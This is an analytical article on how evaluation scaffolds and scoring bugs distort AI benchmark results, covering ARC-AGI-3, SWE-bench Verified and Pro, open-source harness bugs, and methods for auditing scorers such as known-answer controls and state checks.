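| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

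Changing the reasoning effort moved scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only up to three with the adapter. The 99.9% is the highest of six adapter results that average 98.3%, so picking the highest makes little difference here.

The oddest result is that Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little reasoning. This may be because a model with reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the scaffold keeps, while a model that reasons privately loses that work after every move. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, but anyone with the transcripts could check it by comparing the notes from the two runs.

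### 99.9% against 7.8%

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its score of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% in its opening summary but did not name the scaffold there.

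When both models ran in the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement in under two months, and ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change". This difference accounts for 55 of the 92 points between the two headline scores. The other 37 come from moving Astra to the adapter. ARC Prize lists no adapter score for Sol, so it is unknown how far apart the models would be if both used it.

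ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result from then on and to label each clearly. Readers still have to check which page a number comes from. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list covering all its benchmarks, shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single ARC-AGI-3 column without naming the scaffold for either, so a reader could make the same mistake there.

### What each scaffold is good for

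OpenAI is right that a generic scaffold can badly understate a model's ability. Developers train these models to build on their earlier reasoning, and customers who use Sol in ChatGPT or in OpenAI's coding product Codex get a version that does. A test that deletes the reasoning measures the model in a condition few customers will encounter. The size of the loss also varies between models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness, a loss of 48 points. The later GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30 points, falling from 100% to 70.3%.

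ARC Prize responds that keeping good notes is part of what it wants to test. It believes an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the minimal interface. On that view, Gemini's 48-point loss shows a real weakness that the adapter hides. This is reasonable to measure, and the Standard harness also separates the models more clearly, because the adapter scores are all close to 100%.

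Critics usually object to a seller's scaffold because each company adds whatever helps its own model, which makes scores incomparable. This objection applies less to OpenAI's adapter than to most, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on, and ARC Prize ran the test itself. But ARC Prize can't inspect the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries forward, and another company's adapter may do something different under the same label.

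The 62.7% score measures how well Astra plays when it has to keep its own notes, compared with other models under the same restriction. The 99.9% score is more useful to a developer who plans to use OpenAI's memory features. Neither score measures the best performance anyone could get from the model with extra software, which may be what a government worried about dangerous capabilities wants to know.

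That third figure can be far higher. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes a scaffold called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way on the public games, so the same model has scores of 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same set. The last score is somewhat flattering, because Zeng, Wang and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result, and because anyone can study the public games in advance. Even so, Sol's 7.8% in July was far from the limit of what it could do. Opus 5 had similar room to improve. TNW reports that it cleared every level in a scaffold that Nvidia built.

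### Scaffolds on coding benchmarks

Coding agents show the same effect, usually on a smaller scale. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected several cases in which the model stayed the same and the scaffold changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Scaffolds | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent, then xAI's own | 58.6%, then 72% to 75% |
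| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL, then Claude Code | 45.9%, then 55.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Agent, then HAL Generalist | 68%, then 34% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 (medium effort) | SWE-Agent, then HAL Generalist | 46%, then 12% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 (high effort) | Before and after automated tuning | 69.7%, then 77.0% |

Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. Zhang and colleagues credit the SWE-bench Verified scaffold reports to Anthropic and to Vals AI, an outside evaluator. If the lower Grok 4 score came from an outside evaluator and the higher one from xAI, which develops the model, the gap of roughly 14 to 16 points may include differences in settings or in the number of attempts. The scaffold for GPT-5.4 was tuned through a search for improvements, so some of its seven-point gain may not carry over to other tasks.

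On the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard run by the company Morph, the six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the standard SEAL scaffold. Moving Claude Opus 4.5 from SEAL to Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, raised its score by 9.5 points, nearly twice the gap between the best and worst of the six. Anyone who compared a Claude Code score with a rival's SEAL score would therefore see a large lead that might come entirely from the scaffold.

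Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, examined the launch tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published within about a week of one another and found that the companies had copied many of their rivals' numbers from leaderboards and from each other. On AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 19.6%, while Meta gave the same two models 50.3% and 46.7%. Both tables put Opus 5 ahead, but a reader who took the Opus score from Anthropic and the Sol score from Meta would conclude that Sol was ahead by about 20 points. Marie doesn't know why the scores differ but lists the scaffold, benchmark version, tools, budget and scoring as possible causes.

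A reader comparing two scaffolds can't assume that the more elaborate one gave the model an advantage. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the hosting company Vercel in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% after engineers cut its tools from 15 to two.

### Reading a scaffold from its logs

A verifier can find the faults in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute without knowing much about the scaffold's code, by reading the record of what the scaffold sent to the model. The verifier can compare two consecutive requests from the middle of a long attempt. The second should contain everything in the first, plus the model's last action and its result. If the model's reasoning is missing, the scaffold discards it. If the earliest moves are missing, the scaffold truncates the history, and the verifier should check for a summary in their place.

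OpenAI's newer interface complicates this check. A program can send the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers then restore the reasoning, so the reasoning never appears in the saved request. The verifier should look for the identifier instead.

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" covering seven areas. The most useful entries for comparing two scores are the list of tools, the rule for shortening the history, the limits on steps and time, the rules for retrying failed actions, and any checks the software runs on the model's work before accepting it. These checks are easy to miss, but a scaffold that runs the program's tests and sends the model back to fix failures gives it extra attempts, even though the report may count them all as one.

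When two scaffolds differ in several ways, an evaluator has to change one thing at a time to learn which difference matters. Testing OpenAI's change takes four runs: the original scaffold, one with the reasoning restored, one with compaction, and one with both. If restoring the reasoning produces most of the gain, an evaluator who can't use OpenAI's compaction still has a simple fix.

### Splitting the variance

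Zhang and colleagues make a broader argument. They claim that on long tasks, when the models are about equally capable, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice of model does. To test this, an evaluator runs every model in every scaffold and splits the variance of the scores into three parts:

Var(score) = Var(model averages) + Var(scaffold averages) + interaction

A model's average is its mean score over all the scaffolds, and a scaffold's average is the mean score of all the models using it. The interaction is the variation in scores that these averages don't explain. It is zero if changing the scaffold changes every model's score by the same number of points, and it grows as those changes become more unequal.

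The two SWE-bench Verified Mini pairs, which come from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), make a simple example:

| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

Each model's average is 11 points from the overall average of 40, so the model contributes 11² = 121 squared points to the variance. Each scaffold's average is 17 points away, so the scaffold contributes 17² = 289. Both models scored 34 points lower with the second scaffold, so the interaction is zero. The scaffold accounts for 70% of the variance, but Claude leads by 22 points with both scaffolds.

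The newest ARC-AGI-3 scores show a different pattern. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the Standard harness. Fable's score with the adapter is almost certainly 97.72%. ARC Prize lists that score without naming a scaffold, but its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes only those two setups for such models, and Fable's Standard score is different.

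| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | 85.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.72 | 89.46 |
| Average | 75.75 | 98.86 | 87.31 |

The adapter raised Astra's score by 29.7 points and Fable's by 16.5. Fable leads by 10.9 points without the adapter, but Astra leads by 2.3 with it. The model part of the variance is now 2.155² ≈ 4.6 squared points, and the scaffold part is 11.555² ≈ 133.5. In a grid of two models and two scaffolds, the interaction is the square of a quarter of the difference between the two gains, or 3.295² ≈ 10.9. The scaffold therefore accounts for 90% of the variance.

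The ranking of two models reverses between two scaffolds when the interaction is larger than the model part, whatever the size of the scaffold part. If the model part is m² and the interaction is i², one model leads by 2m + 2i in one scaffold and 2m − 2i in the other. These leads have opposite signs exactly when |i| > |m|. In the HAL example, i is 0 and m is 11, so the order stays the same. In the ARC-AGI-3 example, i is 3.3 and m is 2.2, so the order reverses.

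The reversal in ranking isn't very reliable. Both adapter scores are close to 100%, which leaves little room to separate the two models, and the original GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by 3.2 points across effort levels. A 2.3-point lead could easily disappear in a second run. It is safer to conclude only that Fable's lead in the Standard harness does not hold with the adapter.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

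In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination of model and scaffold twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries, no checking and no compression of the history. The improved one added compression and retries after a tool failed. The full one also checked the model's output at every step and could return to an earlier state.

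| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The paper's main result is that the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model. That ratio compares the average variance along the rows with the average variance down the columns, and both averages include the interaction between model and scaffold. Separating out the interaction gives 0.6 squared points for the model, 16.7 for the scaffold and 1.8 for the interaction, so the scaffold's lead is larger than 7.8 to 1.

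The scaffold effect is real, since every model improved at every step. But its size relative to the model effect depends on which models and scaffolds are in the grid. The researchers picked three models because they had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, which nearly guarantees a small model part. They also included a deliberately bare scaffold, without which the scaffold part falls from 16.7 to 6.7. The ARC-AGI-3 grid is just as sensitive. Adding Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.46%, raises the model part from 4.6 to 44.7 squared points, or from 3% of the variance to 14%. The ratio therefore has no single true value, and Zhang and colleagues say they don't claim 7.8 is universal.

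The restriction to "comparable" models has a related problem, which they acknowledge. They judge comparability by leaderboard scores, which already depend on scaffolds.

Their evidence on rankings is weaker than their evidence on scaffolds. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is a single success or failure in 200 attempts. Noise could account for the rest of the pattern too. If chance gave each score in the grid a standard deviation of 2 points, chance alone would produce an average interaction of about 2² × 4/9 ≈ 1.8 and an average model part of about 0.9. A standard deviation of that size is plausible for two runs of 100 tasks. So the grid can't show that the three models respond differently to scaffolds, or even that they differ in ability.

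They also cite WarpGrep, a search tool that put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro when added to a scaffold. They treat this as a visible interaction, but they also report that WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. A tool that helps every model by nearly the same amount can reverse the order of two models only if they were within about a tenth of a point of each other or if only one of them had the tool, and neither case would show much of an interaction.

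The paper's theory treats the scaffold as the controller of a feedback loop and the model as a component whose only memory is what the controller passes to it. This explains well why deleting Sol's reasoning did so much damage. The paper's further claim that no better model can make up for missing feedback is too strong. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra, apparently because Astra took much better notes, which preserved some of the information the controller would otherwise have to keep. The formal claim doesn't cover this comparison, since Sol and Astra aren't closely matched, but the scores do show that a weak scaffold doesn't cap every model at a fixed level.

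Even so, the practical demand in the paper's title is sound. An evaluator who compares agents without naming the scaffolds may be reporting a difference of ten points or more that has nothing to do with the models. The claim that the scaffold matters more than the model holds for models of similar ability tested in scaffolds of unequal quality. Leaderboard comparisons are often of this kind, but a buyer's choice between a cheap model and a leading one usually isn't.

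### One scaffold for all, or a grid

Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. One is the locked-scaffold comparison, which runs every model on the same scaffold. It is cheaper and simpler, and it prevents mistaken comparisons across scaffolds, such as 99.9% against 7.8%. But its ranking holds only for that scaffold, and the results don't show whether another would reverse it. The evaluator's choice of scaffold may therefore unintentionally determine which model wins. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, an evaluator who used only the Standard harness would rank Fable 5.2 clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, while one who allowed only adapters would rank Astra narrowly ahead.

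The other design tests every model with every scaffold, keeping the tasks, time limits and scoring the same. The smallest version has two models and two scaffolds. This design can show whether the models rank in the same order when the scaffold changes, which is what most readers of a ranking want to know. Each combination needs at least two runs to separate the interaction between model and scaffold from random variation.

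A strict grid isn't always possible. OpenAI's adapter restores reasoning that only OpenAI's servers can read, so nobody can run Claude in it. The "Provider Adapter" column therefore contains different software for each company, under the same rule that each model gets its own developer's memory features. The comparison is still fair if the evaluator states this rule and applies it to everyone, but the scaffold part of the variance then reflects the effect of the rule rather than of a single program.

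To support a claim that one model is better than another, an evaluator should test each model with both a generic scaffold and its developer's own. If the same model leads in both tests, the evaluator can say so without much qualification. If the order changes, the evaluator can't name a general winner and should publish both sets of scores, as ARC Prize now does. Locking the scaffold is enough for tracking progress over time because it keeps that part of the test the same from year to year. A company about to buy a coding agent should instead use its own tasks to test the two or three complete products it might buy.

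Cost is the main argument against grids. At Astra's prices for maximum effort, a single run of two models in the Standard harness would cost about $52,000, and adding the adapter runs would bring the total to about $87,000. An evaluator can save money by running the second scaffold on a random part of the benchmark, but this works only for large effects. If two models get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about

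√(0.2/n)

where n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks that is 4.5 points, so the partial grid could confirm a 22-point lead like Claude Sonnet 4.5's but would say almost nothing about a lead of three. With all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified it is 2 points, and even then a three-point lead could be luck.

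## How scoring code goes wrong unnoticed

More tasks and more runs reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a scorer that marks wrong answers as right. The scorer repeats its mistake in every run, so the average approaches the wrong score and its margin of error shrinks.

When scoring code has a bug, the harness still finishes and prints a plausible number, and evaluators have no correct score to compare it with. People mostly look for bugs when a score surprises them, so bugs that produce roughly the expected score last longest.

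### What users of 57 harnesses reported

Zhao and colleagues collected all 19,638 issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions) that users of 57 harnesses had posted on GitHub by 6 January 2026. Two of the researchers independently labelled a random sample of 377. They recorded which stage of an evaluation each issue concerned and, if it was relevant to running an evaluation, its root cause. After settling their disagreements, they wrote instructions for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and refined them until its labels mostly matched theirs. The model then labelled the rest. In total, 16,560 issues were labelled relevant.

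Most of these problems did not involve scoring. The stage in which a harness loads the model, questions and answer keys accounted for 41.4%. The most common causes were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on data (17.2%). Algorithmic error, in which the code runs but calculates the wrong result, caused only 8.3% of problems overall, but it was the leading cause in the assessment stage, where the harness scores the output, at 25.9%.

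These two percentages are consistent. Algorithmic errors make up about 1,370 of the 16,560 issues, and about 740 of them (54.3%) arose in the assessment stage. If those 740 are 25.9% of that stage's issues, the stage had about 2,870 issues, or about one in six of the total.

The study counts reports without weighing their severity, so a typo in the installation guide counts as much as a bug that invalidates a leaderboard. The labels are also approximate, since the model matched the researchers' agreed root causes 89.3% of the time. At that rate it would mislabel about 1,770 issues, which is more than the algorithmic-error category contains. Many of those mistakes would cancel out in the totals, however.

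Wrong scores probably make up more than 8.3% of all faults, because users have to notice a wrong score before they can report it, while a crash is obvious at once. Few harnesses help users notice wrong scores. Only 22.8% calculate the uncertainty of a score, and 8.8% warn the user when a score falls between runs. An error bar can show that an odd result is unlikely to be chance, though it can't reveal a scoring bug by itself.

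Zhao and colleagues included only active open-source projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Their figures therefore don't cover the private harnesses that AI companies use for many of their own published scores.

### Bugs that still produced a score

One of the simplest bugs was in Hugging Face's Evaluate library, in a function for scoring image segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an object. The function should have calculated intersection over union (IoU), but it calculated recall:

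IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of object pixels the model marked, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of pixels it marked outside the object. If the formula leaves out FP, a model can score 100% by marking the whole picture, even when the object fills only a fifth of it and the correct score is 20%. A user found the bug by comparing the function's output with that of another implementation.

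EleutherAI's harness had a bug in ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary. The bug gave Llama 3.1 8B close to the maximum score of 1.0 on every summarisation task in LongBench, a benchmark of long documents. A correct score that high would require summaries that match the references almost word for word. A user noticed the problem after looking up published results. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, the version that introduced LongBench also included a "Longbench bugfix", numbered five places after the user's report. If that fix was for this bug, the bug affected only people who had installed the unreleased development code.

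Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, don't give enough information to answer, so the correct choice is the one that means "unknown". The same harness identified these choices by fixed positions in a list. This worked until someone ran the task on a dataset with a different distribution of answers, and the code misclassified more than 8,000 of them without an error message.

Zhao and colleagues also describe a case in which the same harness scored Llama 2 7B at 61.5% on the quiz benchmark TriviaQA with one inference engine and 7.0% with another. The two engines handled tokens and text generation differently. Someone who used only the second engine might have concluded that the model knew very little.

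In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) describe a bug in a harness they built to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. One part was written in Python and another in Go, and a mismatch between them made the harness record every failed script as a success. A default value in one part hid the verdict that the other had calculated. This can happen if, for instance, one program records "success" unless it receives a verdict, and the other sends the verdict under a name the first doesn't read. Each part can then pass its own tests. Gilda and Gilda's tests of the combined system also missed the bug, as did inspection of the output. They found it only by searching the database in detail.

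Not every suspicious score comes from a bug. Gilda and Gilda also saw scores stop rising at 90.5% of the best known result and suspected the harness, but the scores had stalled because the language model kept choosing the same component for its solutions.

Mature software still contains such faults. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026), in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, list the repairs in the version released in May 2026, about five years after the project began:

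- In GPQA, a clean-up step deleted text in brackets, which damaged mathematical expressions in the answers.
- In the reading test RACE, the prompt kept a blank marker but left out the question.
- The function for calculating a median returned an arbitrary value from the list. (A programmer can cause this by taking the middle item without sorting the list first.)

The GPQA and RACE bugs damaged the test before it reached the model, so even a perfect scorer would have produced a misleading result. First-time contributors to the project fixed all three bugs.

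### A benchmark that a script could pass

ComtradeBench tests whether an agent can collect trade records from an unreliable mock data service. The agent must fetch every page, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the rest. On the published leaderboard, Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* and found two faults that hid each other. The first was in the scaffold, which handled retries, paging, duplicates and submission, so the model only had to fill in a few blanks.

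The second fault was in the scorer, which checked the form of a submission and never compared the records with the true ones. For "correctness", it checked whether the number of rows matched the number the agent had reported. The researchers tried it on some prepared submissions:

| Submission | Score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Correct records, consistent report | 0.987 |
| Invented records, consistent report | 0.987 |
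| No records, tidy report and log | 0.648 |
| Correct records, contradictory report | 0.589 |

An agent that invented all its data would thus have beaten one that collected the right data and described it badly.

To repair the benchmark, the researchers left all the important decisions to the model and scored the records with F₁ = 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of submitted records that are correct, and R is the share of the true records that the agent submitted. They then tested each change separately with seven models on one task, five times per model. In the original scaffold, all seven submitted identical files, so each scorer gave all seven the same score. A better scorer alone would therefore have changed nothing. With the models in control, the two scorers gave these averages:

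| Model | Original scorer | F₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The original scorer ranked four models differently although all four had submitted perfect data. It also gave more than half marks to Llama, which had submitted no correct records. The scores of zero may exaggerate how badly the weakest models handle faults in the service, because those models also struggled with the mechanical task of writing out the records.

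The faulty scorer had also produced a false research result. Before this audit, the researchers had registered a prediction that agents would do worse when faults escalated than when the same amount of trouble came at a constant rate. Under the original scorer, GPT-5 showed a small difference (p = 0.034), which met their criterion for confirmation. When they compared the same submissions with the true records, the difference disappeared.

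This is one small benchmark with an unusually helpful scaffold. The researchers also tried corrupted submissions on the scorers of τ-bench and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and both scorers rejected them. τ-bench does have a separate defect involving agents that do nothing.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives an agent a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and asks for a fix. It grades the fix by running the project's own tests, which the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, while others check that nothing else has broken. Volunteers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests don't reliably show whether a different fix is correct.

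OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove the bad tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. The process removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the final set has 500. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one, partly because the new set has a larger share of easy tasks.

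OpenAI required reviewers to rate how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. Reviewers could report tests that might accept bad fixes only in a free-text box for other problems. OpenAI therefore screened carefully for tests that were too strict but had no systematic check for tests that were too lenient.

In *UTBoost* (June 2025), Yu, Zhu and colleagues found inadequate tests that this process had missed. They used GPT-4o to write additional tests, then examined the cases where an agent's fix behaved differently from the human one. In one task, a function for fitting curves had to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The official test covered only data with gaps in both, so a fix from an IBM agent passed even though it crashed when only x had gaps. The researchers found 26 tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 agent fixes that had passed those tasks were wrong.

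They also found a bug in the harness's parser, which used search patterns to read test names and results from a log. When one test's entry ran over two lines, the parser mistook a comment, "Regression for #9362", for the test's name, so the real test could drop out of the checks. Errors in the lists of required tests affected 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting the parser exposed 79 more wrong fixes, for a total of 169 after removing overlaps.

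The corrections changed the rank of 11 entries, or 24.4% of the leaderboard, which implies about 45 entries in total. On average, each entry had roughly four wrong passes, which raised its score by less than one percentage point. This was enough to change the ranking because the scores were very close and the errors were unevenly distributed.

### OpenAI's audit and the retirement

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of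 them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

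OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found that 82 of them, or 59.4%, were flawed. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 tasks it didn't audit may include more flawed ones. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score was 80.9%, which left little room for real progress.

Models could pass some of the flawed tests by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes verbatim.

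OpenAI audited a sample of tasks that o3 failed, so the audit could reveal little about the wrong fixes that Yu and colleagues had found. If weak tests accept a wrong fix, o3 will often appear to have solved the task, and most such tasks would therefore fall outside the sample.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better. That is a reason to check the findings, but OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model, and anyone can verify the examples of unfair tests. Checking how many tasks are flawed is harder because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each one, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Without those verdicts, nobody can simply remove the flawed tasks and recalculate old scores.

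### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reported that the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages and announced that CAIS's dashboard would track the benchmark too.

Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing the public set, this time with software agents as well as engineers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The agent-based review identified 200 broken tasks, and the human reviewers identified 249. OpenAI now also counted tests that accept incomplete fixes. Human reviewers found such tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-based review found them in 4.1%.

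The best score on these tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least ten points must have come from broken tasks. Tests that accept incomplete work can explain some of those points. The rest may come from memorised fixes, correct guesses about unstated requirements, or tasks that were less broken than the reviewers thought.

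No single public benchmark has taken over since. OpenAI has called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. Ganhotra notes that companies increasingly announce results on private tests, such as OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)". Outsiders can't inspect those tests for the same faults.

### Who noticed first

Outsiders often found problems with SWE-bench first. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI thanks Tao Lin for first pointing out many of the original benchmark's problems. Yu and colleagues reported the weak tests and the parser bug eight months before OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI was itself the outsider when it audited Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. But OpenAI had warned about contamination on the day it released SWE-bench Verified, and its later audit provided the detailed count of unfair tests.

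Users or new contributors found several of the bugs in open-source harnesses. The makers found the faults in ComtradeBench and in Gilda and its harness, both times by checking more than the final scores. These cases can't show who usually notices a bug first, because outsiders can find bugs only in code they can read, and a company that finds one in its private harness may never mention it.

### Which bugs change a ranking

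A bug that lowers every model's score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. It still matters to anyone who relies on the score itself, such as a government checking whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill. A bug changes the ranking only if it affects some models more than others, by enough to close the gap between them. Other bugs give every model nearly the same score, so the scores can no longer be used to rank them.

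| Fault | Does it affect models equally? | Likely effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing brackets in GPQA | Roughly, since every model sees the same damaged text | Small |
| ROUGE-L near 1.0 | Probably, if it inflates every model's score this much | Differences mostly disappear |
| Failures recorded as successes | Yes, every failure becomes a success | Differences disappear |
| ComtradeBench's original scaffold | Yes | All models tie |
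| Recall in place of IoU | No, it favours models that mark too many pixels | Can change |
| "Unknown" answers in BBQ | Probably not, since models differ in how often they give them | Can change |
| TriviaQA with two engines | Only if every model uses the same engine | Can change if they don't |
| Weak tests and parser bug in SWE-bench Verified | No | 11 entries moved |

The unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified began as a fairly even fault. If a share q of the tasks is impossible for every model, and the models' scores on the remaining tasks are s, the published scores are

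(1 − q) × s

With q = 0.164, a 10-point lead shrinks to 8.4 points, but the ranking stays the same. Memorisation makes the fault affect models unequally. If one model has memorised the fixes for half of the 82 flawed tasks and an equally capable model has memorised none, the first passes 41 more tasks and scores 8.2 points higher. That gap is larger than the six-point rise in the best score over the benchmark's last six months.

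## Testing the harness before trusting its scores

People found many of the bugs in SWE-bench and the open-source harnesses only because a score surprised someone. A tester can look for such bugs deliberately, before anyone relies on the scores. Known-answer controls, state checks and metamorphic tests come first because they need no calls to a model. Differential testing needs a second implementation, and fault injection needs a programmer's time. Reading transcripts takes the most work because someone has to repeat it for every new model.

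*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) applies several of these methods to τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of a mock shop or airline and a language model plays the customer. The scorer passes the agent if the database ends up in the right state and the agent's messages contain the required text. The audit found that 1,244 of the 4,073 passes in Chen's earlier results were false.

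### Known-answer controls

A known-answer control is a prepared input whose correct verdict the tester knows in advance. Three of them make a good start:

- An agent that does nothing must fail.
- The reference solution must pass.
- A correct answer in an accepted alternative spelling must pass.

Chen adds an agent that says the required words without changing the database, which must also fail.

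Controls like these would have exposed the scoring faults in ComtradeBench, CORE-Bench and Gilda and Gilda's harness in minutes.

For a multiple-choice test, the controls are a few written replies: the right letter in the requested form, the right letter in bold, a wrong letter, and an empty reply. For a coding benchmark, the do-nothing control is the original program without a fix. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) run this control to see which of a benchmark's tests already pass. Because those tests pass without a fix, they can't show that a fix worked, only that it broke something.

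The tester should run the controls on every task, since each task has its own reference solution and often its own tests. The exception is the do-nothing control, which only works on tasks that require a change to the database. If the right outcome is to refuse the customer's request, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state.

### State checks

To grade an agent's work, a scorer often has to use the same database that the agent used, and it may alter the evidence in the process. Chen wrote five checks for this:

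1. Scoring an episode must not change the database.
2. Scoring the same episode twice must give the same verdict and leave the same database.
3. The verdict must not depend on the order in which the harness scores episodes.
4. If the scorer hits an error partway through, it must restore the database and report the error.
5. When a session ends, the database must still hold what the agent left there, and the harness must not have added any actions.

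The checks compare databases by their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from the full contents, so two databases with the same contents have the same hash.

### How τ-bench's scorer replaced the agent's work

Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel an order, and the agent says goodbye without cancelling it. With the code that Chen originally used, this happened:

1. The session ended, and τ-bench's scorer took a hash of the database, in which the order was still open.
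2. The scorer reset the database, carried out the reference solution, which cancels the order, and took a second hash.
3. The hashes differed, so the scorer returned a fail. This verdict was correct.
4. The scorer finished without restoring the agent's database, which left the reference solution in its place.
5. Chen's harness, which scored each episode separately after the session, called the scorer again. The scorer took a hash of the database, which now held the reference solution, compared it with the reference solution, and returned a pass.

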